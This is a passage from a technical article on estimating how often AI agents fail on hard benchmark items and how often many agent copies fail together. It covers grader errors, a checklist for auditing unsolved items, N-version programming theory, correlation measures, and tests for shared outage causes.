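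The result also depends on whether the agent loses its progress when it fails. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, the 40 failures guarantee a chance of completion below 1% for up to 185 attempts, counting each try at a single milestone as an attempt. If the agent keeps the milestones it has reached, the guarantee covers only 10 attempts. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also assume that the agent is never more likely to succeed in use than when it starts from a prepared milestone, but their method doesn't test this.

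### How grading errors create and hide hard items

So far, a recorded success has meant a real one. If a grader rejects a share u of correct results and accepts a share v of wrong ones, the success probability that evaluators measure is

p(1 − u) + (1 − p)v.

False rejections do little harm if they are random. A grader that rejects 10% of correct results at random multiplies every p by 0.9. If R(k) follows a power law with α = 0.35, this raises R(k) by only about 4%.

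The damage is much greater if the grader rejects the same correct solution every time. For example, a test may require a function name that isn't in the task description. The item's measured p is then near 0 however capable the agent is, and running more trials can't reveal the mistake.

Such faults can be common among the items that agents fail. OpenAI's February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified examined 138 problems that models often failed to solve. At least 59.4% of them, about 82 problems or 16% of the whole benchmark, had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. An agent may still pass some of these tests if it happens to write a solution they accept, so some of the 82 may have a measured p above 0. But anyone who assumed that all 138 problems were valid would have greatly overestimated how often capable agents fail together.

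False passes have the opposite effect. If a grader accepts 1% of wrong results at random, an impossible item has a measured p of 0.01. The chance that it still looks unsolved after 1,000 trials is 0.99^1,000, or about 0.00004. To measure R(1,000), evaluators need a false-pass rate well below 1 in 1,000, far lower than they need to measure average success.

False passes are especially harmful when evaluators drop solved items. At a false-pass rate of 1%, Reset-and-Discard would drop 63% of impossible items within 100 rounds. *More Bang for the Buck* proves that the procedure still solves the most items per attempt as long as u + v is below 1, but this doesn't keep the estimate of the hard-item tail accurate.

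On hard items, most recorded successes may be false. With p = 0.001 and a false-pass rate of 1%, only one recorded success in eleven is real. Such items produce few successes, so evaluators can usually read them all.

### A routine for items that the agent never solved

Evaluators should check unsolved items before they interpret the tail. The following order puts the cheapest checks first.

1. **Look for technical failures.** Search the logs for crashed tools, failed calls to the model and exceeded time or memory limits. Repeat those trials if the fault lies with the test system. If the limits are part of the setup, keep the failures and state the limits.
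2. **Grade a known correct solution.** If the grader rejects it, the item is broken. Then have someone write a second solution from the task description alone, without seeing the tests. If the grader accepts only the first solution, its tests are probably too narrow.
3. **Grade wrong answers.** Submit an empty answer and several plausible mistakes. A few rejections can't establish a low false-pass rate, because even 3,000 rejections in a row only show that the rate is below about 0.1%. Wrong answers from many items can be pooled for this purpose.
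4. **Read a few failed trials.** Check whether the agent misunderstood an ambiguous instruction, lacked some information or gave a correct answer that the grader rejected. If possible, the reader shouldn't know how the grader marked the trial.
5. **Repair the item and run it again.** All trials on a repaired item have to be new, because the repair changes its p.
6. **Run fresh trials on the sound items.** If these fail too, the bound for groups of items limits their average p.

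Evaluators should apply the same checks to a random sample of items that the agent solved. If they repair only the failed items, they correct errors that count against the agent but leave those in its favour. They should also report R(k) before and after the repairs, and the number of items they changed or removed, because a few items can determine the result at large k. If 25 of 500 items have no success in 100 trials and 15 of them turn out to be broken, removing those 15 lowers the estimate of R(100) from 5% to 2.1%.

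## From hard items to many agent copies failing together

Trials on sound items show how often an agent fails in a laboratory. An operator who starts a hundred copies wants to know how many will fail at once. Software engineers faced a similar problem in the 1980s, when they tried to make critical systems safer by having several teams each write a version of the same program.

### Why separately written programs fail together

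Spare components protect hardware because physical parts mostly wear out separately. An exact copy of an ordinary program gives no such protection because it contains the same mistakes. In *N-version programming*, N teams write the program without communicating, all N versions run on the same input, and the system uses the majority output. If the versions failed independently, two versions that each fail on one input in a thousand would fail together on one in a million.

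Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this hope is usually false. They imagined the population of all programs that teams might write for a given task. Let θ(x) be the share of these programs that fail on input x. If the teams are independent random draws from this population, two versions both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs that arise in use gives

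P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. In all other cases, the versions fail together more often than independence predicts, even though the teams never communicated. The chance that a majority of N versions fail, for odd N, is

E[sum over j = (N+1)/2, ..., N of C(N,j) × θ^j × (1 − θ)^(N−j)].

Eckhardt and Lee had no data on θ, so they assumed a distribution they considered plausible. In this distribution, on 99% of inputs no program fails, on the hardest inputs 10% of programs fail, and a single version fails on about two in 10,000 inputs. With five versions, the majority fails roughly a hundred times less often than a single version. If the versions failed independently, it would fail more than a hundred thousand times less often. Reducing the failure probability to below one in a billion takes 17 versions, compared with five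 under independence.

*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, published in 1986, that tested 27 separately written versions of a program on a million cases. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Groups of three versions with majority voting were still about ten times as reliable as single versions on average, but some groups were less reliable than some single versions.

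For agents, items replace inputs and 1 − p replaces θ. An ordinary program either always fails on a given input or never does, so the chance of failure comes from which program a team happens to write. Copies of an agent are the same program, but they can fail on an item in one run and succeed in another.

A hardware model that Hughes published in 1987 is closer to this situation. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, explains it with two identical pumps in an emergency cooling system. If one pump fails to start, conditions are probably hard on pumps of this type, so the other is more likely to fail too:

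P(second fails | first failed) = E[θ] + Var(θ)/E[θ].

Suppose an agent's average success is 0.9. If p follows the Beta(9,1) distribution, one copy's failure raises the chance that another copy fails on the same item from 10% to 18%. If the agent instead always succeeds on 90% of items and always fails on the rest, the chance rises to 100%. The same would be true of an agent with no randomness, because each p would be 0 or 1. Its copies would give no more protection than copies of ordinary software.

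### Mixing different models

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let difficulty depend on the development method, such as the programming language or the way of testing. If θ_A and θ_B are the failure probabilities under methods A and B, then

P(both fail) = E[θ_A·θ_B] = E[θ_A]·E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is negative if the inputs that are hard for A tend to be easy for B. The two versions then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in Knight and Leveson's data and a negative one in a rather artificial experiment with planted errors.

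The formula also applies to two different AI models. The chance that a copies of model A and b copies of model B all fail on the same item is E[(1 − p_A)^a·(1 − p_B)^b]. Evaluators can estimate this chance for one copy of each by running both models on the same items, multiplying the two observed failure rates on each item, and averaging the products.

A mixed pair can't be worse than the average of the two unmixed pairs. The reason is that (θ_A − θ_B)² is never negative, so

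E[θ_A·θ_B] ≤ (E[θ_A²] + E[θ_B²]) / 2.

A mixed pair can still fail together more often than two copies of the better model. If A fails 10% of the time on every item and B fails 50% of the time, two copies of A both fail 1% of the time, but A and B both fail 5% of the time. Littlewood and colleagues note that with majority voting among three versions, mixing can increase the chance of failure even when all the methods have the same average failure rate.

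Different language models also share many of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same answer to multiple-choice questions that both get wrong. Agreement was substantially higher between individually accurate models, and between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. The measure covers only questions both models got wrong, so it doesn't show how often both fail. Such agreement matters most for majority voting, where identical wrong answers can outvote a correct one.

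### How many of a hundred copies fail

Suppose N copies of one agent work on the same randomly drawn item, and their outcomes are independent once the item is fixed. The number of failing copies, J, then has the distribution

P(J = j) = E[C(N,j) × (1 − p)^j × p^(N−j)].

This is the count distribution for N trials, read from the side of failure. R(N) is its last value, where j = N.

On average, N(1 − m) copies fail, where m is pass@1. The variance of J is the sum of N variances, one for each copy, and N(N − 1) covariances, one for each ordered pair of copies. Each variance is m(1 − m) and each covariance is Var(p), so

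Var(J) = N·m(1 − m) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ], where ρ = Var(p) / (m(1 − m)).

The formula multiplies ρ, the correlation between two copies, by N − 1, so even a weak correlation matters in a large group. The table shows results for 100 copies in the three populations with average success 0.9.

| Population | Correlation ρ | Standard deviation of J | At least 20 fail | At least 50 fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
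| Uniform | 0 | 3 | 0.002 | 6 × 10^−24 |
| All-or-nothing | 1 | 30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Beta(9,1) | 0.09 | 9.5 | 0.15 | 0.003 |

Ten copies fail on average in every row. Under Beta(9,1), the chance that at least 20 fail is even higher than in the all-or-nothing population, because many items have a p somewhat below 0.9.

Which items matter depends on the threshold for the share of copies that fail. With many copies, the share that fail on an item is close to 1 − p, so the items on which at least half fail are mainly those with p below one half. Under Beta(9,1), these items make up 0.002 of the population, close to the 0.003 in the table. Twenty trials per item are enough to estimate fairly well how many items have p below one half, but they may leave a wide interval for R(100).

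The same reasoning explains Eckhardt and Lee's warning that, under majority voting, adding versions makes a wrong result more likely on any input that more than half of all programs get wrong. They constructed an example in which seven versions are better than any other number. Voting among copies of an agent has the same problem on every item with p below one half.

### What the correlation leaves out

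Published measurements suggest that the correlation is often large. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim et al., 2025) reports the *intraclass correlation*, the share of total variance that comes from differences between queries. When each outcome is either a success or a failure, this equals ρ. It ranged across models from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a benchmark for agents, and from 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, which tests whether models can find and combine facts from several documents.

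Mustahsan and colleagues treat a high correlation as a sign of consistency and advise trusting an improvement in accuracy only if the correlation also rises. But a high correlation hurts an operator who runs several copies as a safeguard. If average success is 70%, two copies both fail 15% of the time when the correlation is 0.30 and 25% of the time when it is 0.77.

Agents with almost equal average success rates can have quite different pass^k scores. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) ran 12 models three times on each of 73 aircraft emergency tasks in a simulated cockpit. On average, qwen3.7-max succeeded 58.9% of the time and gemini-3.5-flash 59.4%, but their pass^3 scores were 50.7% and 42.5%. The first three moments of any distribution between 0 and 1 must satisfy certain inequalities, so these scores limit the possible values of pass^2, and therefore of ρ. If the scores were exact, ρ would lie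 between 0.71 and 0.82 for the Qwen model and between 0.47 and 0.62 for the Gemini model.

*Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (2026), a study of how agents recover from failures, has data that imply an even higher correlation of 0.85. The study tried three different actions at each of 48 checkpoints and ran each of the resulting 144 branches twice. Both runs succeeded on 85 branches, both failed on 49, and the outcomes differed on ten. Two complete runs of a task would probably agree less often, because each pair of runs here started from the same checkpoint with the same action.

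At a correlation of 0.5, the share of 100 copies that fail on the same item varies about as much as it would for two copies each given a different item.

Even so, ρ doesn't determine how often many copies fail together, since it reflects only the mean and variance of p. These three populations all have an average success of 0.9 and the same ρ of 1/11:

| Population | At least 50 of 100 fail | All 100 fail |
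|---|---|---|
| 55% of items at p = 9/11, the rest at p = 1 | 3 × 10^−13 | 10^−74 |
| Beta(9,1) | 0.003 | 2 × 10^−13 |
| 1% of items at p = 0, the rest at p = 10/11 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

For a similar reason, Eckhardt and Lee doubted that one correlation coefficient could capture how programs fail together, and they worked with the whole distribution of θ instead.

### Copies with separate items

Many deployed copies never work on the same item. A customer service agent may have a hundred conversations at once, each about a different request. If every copy gets its own independently drawn item, the chance that all N copies fail is the product of N separate averages:

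E[1 − p₁] × E[1 − p₂] × ... × E[1 − p_N] = (1 − m)^N.

The number of failures is binomial with failure probability 1 − m, whatever the shape of F. In the all-or-nothing population, the chance that at least half of 100 copies fail therefore falls from 0.1 to 6 × 10^−24, the same value as in the uniform population. Each copy still fails 10% of the time, but each hard item now affects only one copy.

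Intermediate arrangements give intermediate results. In the all-or-nothing population, if ten copies work on each of ten separately drawn items, at least half of the 100 copies fail only when at least five of the items are impossible, which has a probability of 0.0016.

This depends on the items being drawn *independently*. A product recall, for example, can fill a whole day with unusual requests. Suppose the agent's average success is 95% on nine days out of ten and 45% on the tenth. Its overall average is still 90%, but two copies with different items on the same day have a correlation of 0.25. At least half of 100 such copies fail together about 9% of the time. The formula for ρ still works if the average success on a given day replaces p, so an operator can estimate this effect from daily success rates.

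### When deployment brings harder items

All these calculations assume that deployed items come from the same F as the benchmark. Littlewood and colleagues similarly point out that the reliability of ordinary software always depends on the environment it is used in, and that tests can predict it only if test cases occur with the same frequencies as in use.

If evaluators know how the mix differs, they can correct for it by sorting items into types and weighting each type by its share in deployment:

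R(k) in deployment = sum over types of (share in deployment) × (R(k) for that type).

Suppose 98% of benchmark items have p = 0.95 and 2% have p = 0.005, but the harder type makes up 10% of deployed items. Average success falls from 93% to 86%, and R(100) rises from 1.2% to 6.1%. When nearly all joint failures come from one type of item, R(k) grows almost in proportion to that type's share. The estimate is also less certain than the benchmark's size suggests, because in a benchmark of 500 items, the 6.1% depends almost entirely on ten of them.

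Reweighting requires a sensible choice of types. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) tested language models on problem templates filled with different values and found that a few parameter values caused a large fraction of the failures. A workload with more of those values can have a much higher failure rate on the same templates, and sorting the items by template would miss the difference.

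No weighting can account for item types that are missing from the benchmark. If 3% of deployed items belong to such types, they may add anything from 0 to 3 percentage points to R(k). Milletarì and Kundu point out that extra attempts can't correct an unrepresentative mix, so more trials on the existing items won't narrow this range.

An operator can also make the mix harder by trying one copy first and sending an item to a hundred more only if that copy fails. In the example above, the harder type makes up 2% of all items but 29% of the items on which the first copy fails, so the chance that the next hundred copies all fail is 17% instead of 1.2%. In general, this chance is R(101)/R(1), which evaluators can calculate from the same F.

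### When copies share more than the item

Unlike the trials in a careful evaluation, deployed copies may read the same misleading document, write to the same notes, depend on the same server or send each other messages. Their outcomes can then be correlated even when the item is fixed.

An ordinary benchmark may reveal little about the risk that many copies fail together. Suppose a shared service is down 1% of the time, which makes every copy fail, and the rest of the time each copy independently succeeds on every item with probability 0.9. If evaluators run each trial on a separate occasion, they find p = 0.891 on every item and no sign of dependence. They would then estimate the chance that 100 copies all fail at about 10^−96. If the copies run at the same time, the true chance is 1%.

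Reliability engineers describe such shared causes with the *β-factor*, the chance that when one component fails, the others have also failed from a common cause. In the outage example it is 0.01/0.109, or about 0.09. Littlewood cites earlier work on hardware that put realistic values between 0.07 and 0.4. He also questions whether the factor stays constant as components improve, and the example shows why it may not. If success outside outages rises from 90% to 99%, each copy's failure rate falls from 10.9% to 2%, but the β-factor rises to 0.5. The chance that all copies fail stays at 1% because the improvement doesn't affect outages.

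Messages between copies can have a similar effect. Suppose that every copy adopts the first copy's answer 20% of the time, and otherwise they work independently. With p = 0.9, each copy still succeeds 90% of the time, but all of them fail about 2% of the time, however many there are. Messages can also change p. If a copy that finds a good solution can convince the others, their average success rate will be higher than in isolated trials.

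### Limits for any kind of dependence

We can bound the chance that all the copies fail without knowing how they influence each other, assuming only that each copy on its own still succeeds with probability p.

The k copies can all fail only if the first one fails, so the chance that they all fail is at most 1 − p. It equals 1 − p if the copies always have the same outcome.

For the lower limit, the chance of at least one success can't exceed the sum of the k individual chances, which is kp. Li, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *QuasiMoTTo*, use this fact to limit pass@k on a single item. Hence

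max(0, 1 − kp) ≤ P(all k fail) ≤ 1 − p.

The probability that all k copies fail reaches its lower limit when their successes are spread as widely as possible. For example, suppose each copy has an arc of length p on a wheel of circumference 1, the arcs lie end to end, and a copy succeeds when the pointer stops on its arc. If kp is less than 1, the arcs don't overlap, so at most one copy succeeds and all fail with probability 1 − kp. If kp is at least 1, the arcs cover the wheel, so at least one copy always succeeds.

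Li, Zhan and colleagues used a related idea to make repeated sampling more efficient. They replaced the independent random numbers used to generate each sample with evenly spaced ones. Each answer kept its usual probability, but the samples in a batch overlapped less. On four kinds of puzzle, this matched the pass@k of independent sampling with 25% to 47% fewer samples. The benefit for a single item can be greatest at k = 1/p, where a batch of independent samples contains a success about 63% of the time and a perfectly coordinated batch always does. The models were small and wrote short answers, so the result may not apply to agents on long tasks. Coordination can't help with an impossible item, for which both limits are 1.

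Averaging the limits over F gives

E[max(0, 1 − kp)] ≤ P(all k fail) ≤ 1 − pass@1.

The upper limit doesn't depend on k or on the shape of F, and evaluators can estimate it from one trial per item. It is 0.1 for all three populations with average success 0.9, whereas with independent trials R(100) ranges from 10^−100 to 0.1 across them.

On Thinkingbox, Kimi-K3 has a much lower R(20) than GPT-6 Astra but almost the same average success. Kimi-K3's advantage depends on the copies remaining independent, because with strong enough dependence, all 20 copies could fail together on about 43% of items for Kimi-K3 and 42% for Astra.

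The chance that at least half the copies fail can exceed 1 − pass@1. On average, a share 1 − p of the copies fail on an item. This average is at least half the probability that at least half the copies fail, so that probability is at most 2(1 − p). If average success is 0.9, at least half the copies can fail together up to 20% of the time. In the uniform population, this limit would be reached if exactly half the copies, chosen at random, failed on 20% of occasions and none failed otherwise.

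### Testing for shared causes

Running copies at the same time can reveal shared causes of failure that separate trials miss. For each of many items, evaluators can run one pair of copies together, under the conditions planned for deployment, and run the two copies of another pair on separate days. They then compare how often both copies in a pair fail. If the item alone links the outcomes, the two rates should differ only by chance. A higher rate for the pairs run together suggests another shared cause.

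In the outage example, both copies fail 2.0% of the time when they run together and 1.2% when they run on separate days. Detecting this difference reliably would take about 3,800 pairs of each kind, spread over the same number of occasions. Larger groups are more efficient for finding outages. If 20 copies run together and all fail on an item that the agent normally solves 90% of the time, that single event is strong evidence of a shared cause.

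Repeating trials on several days can also show whether an item's success probability changed between days. Suppose an item has ten trials on each of five days, with 10, 10, 0, 10 and 10 successes. The overall success rate is 80%, but if every trial had p = 0.8 independently, the chance of no successes on a given day would be about one in ten million. Something must have changed on the third day. The cause may have been an outage or an update to the model or a tool, so evaluators should record versions and keep the logs.

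To test the effect of messages, evaluators can run groups of copies on the same items with and without the message channel, in random order. They should compare both average success and joint failure, since messages may raise both. Several copies making the same mistake doesn't show that messages caused it, because a hard item can mislead isolated copies in the same way.

For outages and other causes that affect every copy at once, the number of separate occasions matters more than the number of trials. A hundred thousand trials in one afternoon may sample only one state of the server. The same limit of about 3/n that applies to n trials without a success applies to n occasions without a shared failure. If evaluators test on 30 separate days and see no shared failure, the chance of one on any given day could still be almost 10%.
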